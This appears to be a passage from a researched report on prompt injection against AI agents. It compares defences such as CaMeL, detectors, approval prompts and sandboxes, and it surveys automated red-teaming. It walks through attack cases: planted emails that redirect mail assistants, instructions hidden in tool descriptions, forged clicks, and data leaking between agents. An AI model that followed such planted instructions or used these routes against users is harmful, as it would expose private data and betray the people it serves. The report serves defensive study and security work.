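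The largest gap in this evidence is data on attacks inside private systems. Google chose the public web because it is easy to observe. The attacks on workplace assistants described earlier mostly arrived through email, support tickets, web forms and shared documents, which no public archive contains. An attacker who wants one company's files has no reason to put the attack on the public web. Security companies see some of this private traffic through their products, but they see only their own customers' traffic and detect only the attacks their tools recognise.

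Successful attacks may also go unreported, because victims may not notice them or may prefer to keep quiet.

The small number of confirmed victims is still some evidence that attacks causing obvious losses are not widespread. Security companies look hard for such cases, and a large theft through a hijacked agent would be excellent publicity for their products, so widespread attacks would probably have been discovered by now. Small or carefully targeted thefts could have escaped notice.

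The Alibaba messages became public because a developer looked at the tool's output and posted it on a forum. Cornelißen advises companies whose agents use cloud tools to search their logs from late November onwards for the same message and check whether the agent then read local settings or sent anything back, which is possible only if they kept those logs.

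## Experiments on defences

Developers protect a chatbot mainly by training the model to refuse harmful requests and by filtering what users type. Neither helps much when an honest user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, because the request is harmless and there is nothing to refuse or filter out. The attacker's text arrives later, in a tool output, and may be an instruction to do something as ordinary as forwarding a file.

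Developers can defend agents by training the model to give tool outputs less authority, screening those outputs before the model reads them, asking the user to approve actions, or limiting what the agent can do regardless of what it reads.

### Training models to discount tool outputs

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, described earlier, and Meta's SecAlign are both defences that rely on training the model. Wen and colleagues describe SecAlign as changing the training examples so that the model follows instructions in the user's part of the input and ignores any in the data.

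*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on the easiest AgentDojo tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.24% of the time before extra training and 0.91% after training on examples. None succeeded after a second round, which taught the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. These rates are consistent with 330 runs at each stage, which would mean 14 successful attacks, then three, then none. Under attack, the model completed 24.85% of the users' tasks at first, 31.82% after the first round and 28.18% after the second. The second round may have reduced task completion, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

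Evidence on SecAlign is mixed. *INFUSE* (2026) tested three defences, and only SecAlign measurably reduced attacks. The paper compared each SecAlign model with the Llama model it came from. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks on a SecAlign model succeeded 17.5% of the time, the same rate as on an undefended agent. That agent apparently ran on a different, newer model, so the equal rates don't show that SecAlign's training had no effect.

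Most companies rent their models and can't retrain them, so they depend on the developer for this protection. Training can also make a model slightly worse at other tasks, as it did for GPT-5-Mini's chat answers.

### Screening incoming content

A detector is a separate program, often a small language model, that reads each tool output before the agent's model does. If it finds a suspicious passage, the detector can cut it out, discard the whole output or add a warning.

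That choice affects how much work the agent can still do. *The Devil is in the Context* tested two detectors on newly generated attacks. Attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 7.5% of the time with either detector. But the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor, a method that shares its name with the company behind FrontierBreach, and only 40% with a classifier built on the language model DeBERTa. PromptArmor tries to remove the planted instruction and keep the rest of the text, which may explain part of the gap. The published rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 test cases. If so, each detector stopped only about four attacks that would otherwise have worked. The difference in completed tasks, about 20 of 40, is much harder to attribute to chance.

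*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the agent's proposed action as well as the text. After each tool output, the system reruns the model's decision with any instructions removed from the outside text and everything else unchanged. If the agent no longer proposes the action, the outside text probably caused it. The system then cleans the text and lets the agent continue. In AgentDojo tests with three models, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed 76.1% of users' tasks while under attack. False alarms occurred in 2% to 5% of harmless cases, and the reruns add time and expense.

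Honest outside text can also cause an action. If a user asks an agent to follow a project maintainer's advice, the right action should disappear when that advice is removed. The system must therefore still separate evidence from instructions when it cleans the text, which is difficult if an attacker has supplied false facts instead of commands. Attackers who adapt to the defence have also beaten most of the published detectors they have tried.

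### Asking the user

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the best available evidence on how carefully people check approval prompts, reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of them. That figure alone is weak evidence of careless checking, because most of the actions are probably safe.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

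Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, checks each tool call. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also published the results while promoting auto mode. But real users behave similarly. At some point, 62% of them have skipped all permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

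Prompts also slow the work by interrupting it. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

People look harder at larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it asks them to approve, compared with 3% of individual actions. Asking users to approve fewer, larger decisions might therefore work better. But a plan approved before the agent starts reading can't reveal an attack that arrives later, so the approval protects against that attack only if other software holds the agent to the plan.

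### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, does hold the agent to a plan. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and uses tools while another reads untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

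1. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python: fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address, send a reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only something in the form of an email address.
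4. The interpreter labels the address with where it came from and who may read it. Because the address came from the email, it is no more trustworthy than the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy for the mail tool. If the policy allows only trusted recipients and this address is unknown, it can ask the user.

Suppose an attacker wrote the latest email and planted an instruction to forward the whole inbox. Only the second model reads the instruction, and it can't forward anything. The program has no step that forwards the inbox either. The second model could still be misled into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and in Willison's original design the reminder would then have gone to the attacker. The labels and the check in step 5 prevent this.

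CaMeL thus fixes the commands before the untrusted data arrives, as parameterised queries do for databases. The labels, called capabilities, address Hardy's complaint that his compiler had no way to distinguish whose authority it was using.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, show how software can pass such labels on. Their extension of CaMeL ranks four origins from most to least trusted: the program itself, the user, outside tools and the model that reads untrusted text. A value *z* computed from *x* and *y* takes the less trusted origin:

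origin(*z*) = max(origin(*x*), origin(*y*))

Here a higher number means less trust. An attacker can't remove the label by having the agent summarise or combine the data. The extension also checks the whole program before any tool runs. CaMeL's own policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed".

### What CaMeL costs in useful work

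Google DeepMind first reported that an agent using CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, and Tallam and Miller repeated that figure in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). Google DeepMind's revised paper gave 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) accordingly describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks with comparable task performance.

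Later trials confirmed the security but found a much greater loss of usefulness. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, November 2026) compared five defences on 15 openly available models, most of them small. All five use software to enforce rules, but the rules come from different sources.

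| Defence | What the software enforces | Successful attacks, of 13,935 | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | Permissions written by the agent's model | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A plan of tool calls written by the model | 435 | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | An expected sequence of calls and a checklist, both written by the model | 214 | 35.7% | 28,100 |
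| CaMeL | A program written by the model and policies written by people | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | Rules that fixed code derives from the tool descriptions | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

A mistake by the model can give an attacker permission to act with Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, but with CaMeL it usually means that the program doesn't run. On one model, this happened in 68% of runs. Small models write poor programs, so these results probably overstate how often CaMeL's programs would fail to run for a company that uses a leading model.

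In CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own design, the model writes no rules and chooses which changes to make before it reads any tool output. Fixed code allows a change only if its recipient, amount or target appears in the user's request. CapLite stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as it did undefended. The agent must ask the user before, for example, sending a document to an address that appears only in an email, and the trial counted each such question as a failure. These questions explain only 8% to 12% of the failures. More often, the model's plan left out a necessary change.

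Some designs interfere less with ordinary tasks because they offer weaker security guarantees. In Wen and colleagues' AgentSys, a separate "worker" agent reads each tool output and passes only the requested fields to the main agent. On AgentDojo, 0.78% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 64.36% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.54% without the defence. The main agent still chooses its next step based on what the workers return, so a field that holds free text could carry a planted instruction.

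A design that works with well-defined tools may also fail elsewhere. In *INFUSE*, a CaMeL-style control made no measurable difference to attacks on agents that used a command line, possibly because it is hard to write a useful policy for a single tool that can run any command. *INFUSE* limits the finding to its own adaptations of CaMeL and Progent.

### What CaMeL's guarantee leaves out

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the program, and its policies restrict where data can go. In the urgent email scenario, the attacker could not have made the agent mark the notice as read, because a program for checking the inbox would not include that step. But the model that reads the messages could still have left the notice out of its summary. Tallam and Miller suggest checking the final reply for manipulation, which would again rely on a detector.

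The design also assumes that the user wrote the request. In SearchLeak, a link submitted a request as if the employee had typed it. Under this design, that would have given the attacker control of the plan. Even a harmless program can reveal private data through its behaviour. If the number of requests it makes to a website depends on a secret number, the website's owner can learn about that number by counting the requests.

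Writing the whole program before reading any outside text doesn't work for tasks where the user wants that text to determine what happens next. For example, an agent told to carry out the steps in a colleague's document has to read the document first.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a related problem, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out what to do in each situation it could foresee. The resulting programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of computer tasks. An attacker still couldn't add a step, but could influence which branch the agent took. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice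 could get the agent to click it. A policy can't easily prevent this, because a click has no fixed meaning that the software can check.

Connecting several protected agents can also break the guarantee. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave one agent access to a database of job applicants, another the ability to send messages, and a third the job of coordinating them. All three used CaMeL, without extra policies on where data could go. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the request as if it came from its user. A planted instruction therefore reached a planning model, and the messaging agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

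Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. Across their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with the fix. The fix reduced the useful work agents did, though less for more capable models.

Finally, somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this and warn that users may tire of approving exceptions. If a policy asks the user to approve every email to an unfamiliar address, that final check may work no better than the approval prompts in Anthropic's experiment.

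### The Rule of Two

A company can limit an agent without adopting a new architecture. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check.

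An ordinary email assistant has all three. Its owner could let it read messages only from trusted senders, block its access to private data, or require a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. Each option makes the assistant less useful. An assistant that reads only trusted senders can't deal with a new customer, and one that can't open private mail is of little use outside a test environment.

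An agent can sometimes change which two properties it has partway through a task. In Meta's example, an agent searches the web first, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The count of properties also starts over in a new session, but only if the agent doesn't carry planted text over in its memory or saved files.

The rule is meant to prevent the most serious harms, but Meta says it doesn't stop planted text from putting false information in an answer. The rule also leaves room for judgement about what counts as sensitive. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete files breaks the rule only if the files are important.

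### Least privilege, sandboxes and outgoing traffic

Meta presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. An agent that answers questions about invoices needs to read them, but not to change them or open the payroll. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that signing in with a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised.

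The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, discusses granting access for one task and withdrawing it afterwards. This approach is awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from new email.

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, that keeps a program away from the rest of the computer. A misled agent can still damage whatever is inside, so the sandbox helps only if the owner keeps valuable files and credentials out of it.

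Software can also watch an agent from the operating system. Argus, built by Kashyap and colleagues, monitors the requests that programs make to open files, start other programs or use the network. It blocks requests that don't fit the user's task and lets the agent try another way. In a November 2026 trial with four leading models, it stopped between 61.1% and 100% of attacks, depending on the model, and preserved about 97% to 98% of useful work. That is a much smaller loss of useful work than CaMeL caused in later trials. Argus enforces its decisions outside the agent, but this doesn't make it a firm limit, because in unclear cases it must interpret whether an action matches the user's request.

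Limits on outgoing traffic can be firmer. Anthropic designed Claude's web-fetching tool to open only exact addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that an attacker couldn't get Claude to send out private data by adding it to a web address. But the tool also followed links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following those links, which closed the gap but also took away a useful way to browse.

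### Better models or outside limits

Anthropic's staff are confident that models and classifiers now handle most of the danger. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said in summer 2026 that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test its models on 72 injection scenarios that the company had not seen. The firm ran each scenario ten times, and no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

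Auto mode made little difference to that result, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, a similar automatic reviewer cut the attacks' success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

The test is good evidence of progress, but it is less conclusive than 720 failed attacks might seem. As with FrontierBreach, repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent, so the number of scenarios matters more. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible with attacks working in up to about 4% of scenarios. The attackers also wrote the attacks against an older Claude model and could not adapt them to the new ones.

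Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but objects that its classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He argues that a 99% detection rate is not good enough for security, because attackers look for the remaining 1%. He also doubts that any classifier could recognise a project whose ordinary-looking setup instructions install a malicious package.

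Later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Claude Code downloaded a file from a website and then ran hostile code from it. In a few runs Claude noticed and tried to stop the program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. One commenter pointed out that the model never followed a planted instruction, so this wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense. Rehberger recommends running the agent in a sandbox, restricting its outgoing traffic and keeping credentials away from it. These measures would limit the damage from an attack whether or not it counts as prompt injection.

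Anthropic has shown that its classifier is better than a tired person clicking "approve", while Willison and Rehberger compare it with an agent that has no access to anything valuable. If a coding agent can do its job without customer data or production passwords, the company can withhold them with little disadvantage and doesn't have to decide how far to trust the model.

Strict limits would remove much of the purpose of an assistant that must read strangers' email, consult private files and send replies, so its owner has to rely partly on the model to resist attacks. A low failure rate may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a draft that someone can delete, but not if it is a payment that nobody can recover. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining both kinds of protection, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems. Anthropic's own experiment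 suggests that people will review changes well only if the agent rarely asks them to.

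## Whether new attacks can be foreseen or must be found by experience

A sandbox limits the damage even from attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Training and detectors depend much more on knowing what attacks look like, so a company that relies on them needs someone to find new attacks before criminals do.

Developers and officials mostly expect to find new attacks by trial and error. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), security usually improves as developers test real systems hard, react to failures and ship fixes. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, which it compares to scams aimed at people. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise writes that it isn't a problem you solve "and move on".

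### Reasons to expect surprises

Attackers adapt to the systems they target. NIST's testers showed this by writing new attacks for a model that resisted the old ones well. Zou notes that the successful attacks from Gray Swan's first contest were not in any fixed benchmark. CAISI calls AI security evaluations "a continuously moving target", almost the same phrase Greshake and colleagues used in 2023.

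Language also gives attackers more options than anyone could list. According to Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, attackers have to refine an injection repeatedly, based on how the system responds, before it succeeds. Intuition is a poor guide to what will work. In Latent Space's June 2026 podcast *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter points out that some things that would never fool a person do fool AI systems.

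Each company also puts together its own system. With 20 connectors, there are 190 possible pairs and more than a million possible combinations, too many to test one by one. In SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026), Corbridge, who tests security by attacking systems, says agents are hard to secure for three reasons: these connections are growing, agents don't always behave the same way, and the model at their core can be coerced.

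The models change quickly too. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and had reached GPT-5.6 by July 2026. A new model may resist old attacks and still be vulnerable to one that nobody has tried.

These are good reasons to expect new wordings and new routes into agents, but weaker reasons to think that nobody can foresee what an attack will do. Some of the people who give these reasons also have a commercial interest in the answer. Gray Swan sells testing, and a company that sells agents may prefer to describe failures as a normal part of progress. Corbridge compares the present to the early web, when SQL injection was widespread. But SQL injection kept spreading for more than a decade after people first described it, which suggests that the web's problem was more a failure to use known fixes than a lack of discoveries.

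### What Greshake and colleagues foresaw

The 2023 paper on indirect prompt injection is a good test of foresight because Greshake and colleagues built mock applications, including an assistant that read and sent email, before Bing Chat and ChatGPT's plugins launched. They classified attacks by harm rather than technique so that their categories would still apply as techniques changed.

| Harm foreseen | Where they tested it in 2023 | Later evidence from real products |
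|---|---|---|
| Theft of information | Bing Chat and a mock application | Shown in Microsoft 365 Copilot and other office assistants |
| Fraud | Bing Chat | Shown: browser agents clicked to buy a product because of a fake review |
| Intrusion, including remote control | Mock applications, and GitHub Copilot with mixed results | Shown: coding agents gave away keys and exposed a computer to remote control |
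| Malware, including text that spreads itself | Harmful links in Bing Chat, self-spreading text in a mock mail assistant | Partly shown: coding agents ran an outsider's commands, and ServiceNow's agents passed on planted instructions that did not copy themselves |
| Manipulated content | Bing Chat | Shown: hidden text altered a draft in Copilot for Word |
| Loss of service | Bing Chat | Attempted: Google found web text that sends agents to a page that never finishes loading |

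They had already demonstrated five of these harms, at least in part, in Bing Chat, so the list was only partly a forecast. Their more impressive prediction was that outsiders would steal data by emailing assistants that could read private material. They couldn't test this on Microsoft 365 Copilot because they had no access to it, but Aim Security demonstrated such a theft from that product about two years later. They also expected attacks to arrive in images and to spread between cooperating agents.

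The list was so broad that it could hardly have been wrong. Greshake and colleagues thought that every known kind of cyber threat might have a counterpart in these systems. That gives a company reason to be careful, but the company can't use it to predict which product will fail or how. Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs* describes how planted text got GitHub Copilot to change its own settings and then run commands without asking the user. This counts as intrusion, but someone still had to discover that the agent could edit those settings.

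The paper doesn't describe at least four of the later attacks:

- instructions hidden in a connector's tool descriptions;
- outside text that imitates a tool's own records;
- forged clicks, which start a task without adding any text;
- a supplier's attempt to question its customers' agents.

Nobody could have described the MCP attack in detail before MCP appeared in November 2024. The forged clicks were easier to foresee, because web developers have long had to check whether a click is genuine.

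Greshake and colleagues were less successful at predicting defences. They considered training, filters, a supervising model and analysis of a model's internal activity, but not tighter limits on what an agent is allowed to do. They also found that attacks often worked at the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes, but attacking the leading models now usually takes far more effort.

### Who found each attack first

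Foreseeing a harm helps only if someone finds the actual weakness before attackers use it. The table gives the earliest known report of each of nine discoveries. The date of Invariant Labs' demonstration comes from rawveg's *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised*.

| Date | Discovery | Who found it | Harm known at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Prompt injection in GPT-3 | Preamble | None |
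| February 2023 | Indirect prompt injection | Greshake and colleagues | None |
| January 2025 | Theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot through an unopened email | Aim Security | None, according to Microsoft |
| April 2025 | Instructions in tool descriptions | Invariant Labs | None |
| October 2025 | Coding agents giving away keys on GitHub | Guan | None |
| December 2025 | Text aimed at an AI that reviews advertisements | Unit 42 | Already in use, with no confirmed success |
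| July 2026 | Outside text that imitates trusted records | Choi and colleagues | None |
| July 2026 | Websites that try to make agents pay | Zscaler | Already in use, with no known victim |
| November 2026 | A cloud supplier's message to customers' agents | ZengLeiPro and Kettle | Already in use, with no agent known to have complied |

Researchers found six of the nine attacks before anyone is known to have used them. Attackers may have used some of the six earlier, since they don't announce their discoveries as researchers do.

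The three attacks already in use all appear in the second half of the table. In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents with planted text. Researchers' lead over criminals may therefore be shrinking, although security companies have also been looking harder for attacks in use.

An attack that is discovered late could affect many companies at once. Kolter warns that most companies rely on a few models and agents, such as Codex and Claude Code, so one new attack could work against everyone who uses them.

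### How Google organises the search

Gavish describes how Google looks for new attacks on Gemini in Workspace, its set of office applications:

1. **Discovery.** Google's own testers and automated attackers try to break the products. Google also pays outsiders for discoveries, invites some of them to attack unreleased features at live events, and follows public reports of attacks on other products.
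2. **Cataloguing.** Staff reproduce each new attack, check whether they already have it, label it by technique and harm, and assign someone to deal with it.
3. **Expansion.** Software called Simula generates variants of the attack.
4. **Repair.** Google can change some rules quickly, such as which links to remove or which tools an agent may use in sequence. It uses the variants to retrain its detectors and Gemini itself, which takes longer.
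5. **Measurement.** Google runs simulated attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs, with and without the new defence.

Two of the four sources of new attacks are outside Google, so the company evidently doesn't expect to foresee every attack itself. Fast rule changes are also useful when an attack is already public and retraining would take too long.

Gavish writes that Gemini has become much better at ignoring planted instructions, but gives no success rates and doesn't say how many attacks are in the catalogue. The measurements also rely on variants of attacks Google already has. Google keeps some variants out of training for testing, but a model could do well on those and still fail against a different kind of attack.

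### Attackers trained by AI developers

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) calls existing ways of testing models a bottleneck because they don't scale. OpenAI has therefore trained models to attack its own agents. The attacker it described in December 2025 wrote a text to plant, watched a simulation of the browser agent's response, and revised the text several times before its final attempt. It could also read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see.

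OpenAI reports that this attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. One new class of attack led the company to update its Atlas browser. In a demonstration, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email got it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

To build a stronger attacker, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained attacking and defending models together. They rewarded the attacker for valid attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new attacks. With only one defender, it often settled on a few strategies, so the researchers used many defenders.

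GPT-Red was tested against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-Red* (2026) gives success rates of 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for human testers. GPT-Red also attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

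GPT-Red found that planted text can mislead a model by resembling the model's own reasoning. When attacks of this kind were typed into a chat in tests, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them, while GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%. Ye and colleagues found the same kind of attack independently, so a capable attacker could probably have done so too.

It is less clear whether this training prepares a model for other people's attacks. When OpenAI ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 in the Arena scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded, but GPT-5.6 had learned from the same attacker. In November, about a third of PromptArmor's attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. The rates aren't directly comparable because the tests used different tasks, but outsiders could evidently still find attacks that worked.

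Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. Kolter says that Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, is now better than people at breaking models. His co-founder Matt Fredrikson adds that this holds for set tasks in a fixed time, and he doesn't consider Shade superhuman yet.

### Many successes from a few ideas

An automated attacker can succeed thousands of times with only a few ideas. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. PISmith had a 68.75% success rate and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer had a 33.39% success rate and produced 4,282.

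The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested both versions with three attacks that neither had been trained on. The strongest attack hijacked the version trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other version in 11. That gap could be due to chance, but Zorz reports that the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups tested.

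He and colleagues think the attackers kept reusing the same few strategies. Both tools encouraged variety but measured it by differences in the text, so RL-Hammer could meet its target by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words.

PIPETTE breaks successful attacks into recurring components, and gives the attacker an extra reward when a new attack succeeds in a way those components don't account for. After training on the results, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up slightly from 61.86%. Three models were also tested against attackers who could revise their text about 250 times, and these attackers still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

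The same problem could affect Google's synthetic variants if they differ mainly in wording. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that Google's automated testing of Gemini 4 rewards new techniques, but that Google has published no figures on how many techniques the testing covers. AutoPI itself works through a fixed catalogue, which makes coverage measurable, but only for techniques already in the catalogue.

Automated attackers also tend to search only where people direct them. According to *ASPIRE* (2026), most methods begin with a chosen goal, a chosen entry point or a fixed definition of success. GPT-Red's training gave it a goal and a place to put its text. Such a search can find a new way to mislead an agent through an email, but it wouldn't discover that another browser extension can forge a click. ASPIRE is one of the few attempts to search an agent's whole workflow for weaknesses.

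Developers have one advantage over most outsiders. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points to significant barriers to transferring attacks between open models and the leading ones. A developer can avoid these barriers by training an attacker directly against its own model, but it can't train one against every mix of connectors and permissions that its customers will create.

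### What older theory could predict

The broad class of attack was predictable long before language models. AI Engineer, a site for developers, traces the relevant rules to work by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975: check every access, refuse it unless permission has been given, and grant only the authority a task needs. These rules and Hardy's confused deputy were already reasons not to give a program that reads strangers' text all of an employee's access.

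More recent evidence supports this view. Unit 42 built the same application with two agent frameworks and ran the same attacks on both. Most of the weaknesses came from insecure designs, poor settings and unsafe tools rather than from either framework. A reviewer could look for these problems before anyone used the system.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that existing security frameworks were not designed for the problems agents create. That criticism is fair when a framework assumes a program will do only what its code specifies, but it doesn't make least privilege any less useful.

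In July 2026, Constantin reported that four research teams had broken agents in four ways within ten days, and attributed all four attacks to the same flaw. Researchers could have predicted the flaw from theory, but people still had to find the four ways to exploit it. Anyone applying the lethal trifecta to Microsoft 365 Copilot would have seen that it could leak data, but not that an approved Microsoft service would pass the data on.

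A restrictive design makes it less important to find every attack route in advance. CaMeL, for example, works against planted commands even if their wording is new. Because such designs also limit what an agent can do, they are most useful where the possible harm is serious and the task is simple enough to plan in advance.

### Learning from other companies' failures

Google follows public reports of attacks on other companies' products, so a company that doesn't disclose a weakness may delay other companies' defences as well as its own customers'. The makers of the coding agents Guan attacked published no advisory, so other developers had to wait for Guan's own publication, six months after the first report to Anthropic.

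Publishing every detail would also help attackers. Companies can publicly describe the weakness and the dangerous settings, but give the attack itself only to people who need it for testing. Similarly, Gray Swan is giving CAISI the data from its Arena contest, including the strategies participants used, and CAISI will use it to improve its tests.

*Meet GPT-Red* (2026), a page from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions the launch of FLARE-AI, a crowdsourced platform that aims to improve transparency through a central system. It could help if users and researchers report the weaknesses they find, but it can't make up for everything companies leave out, such as whether anyone used an attack before the company fixed the weakness.
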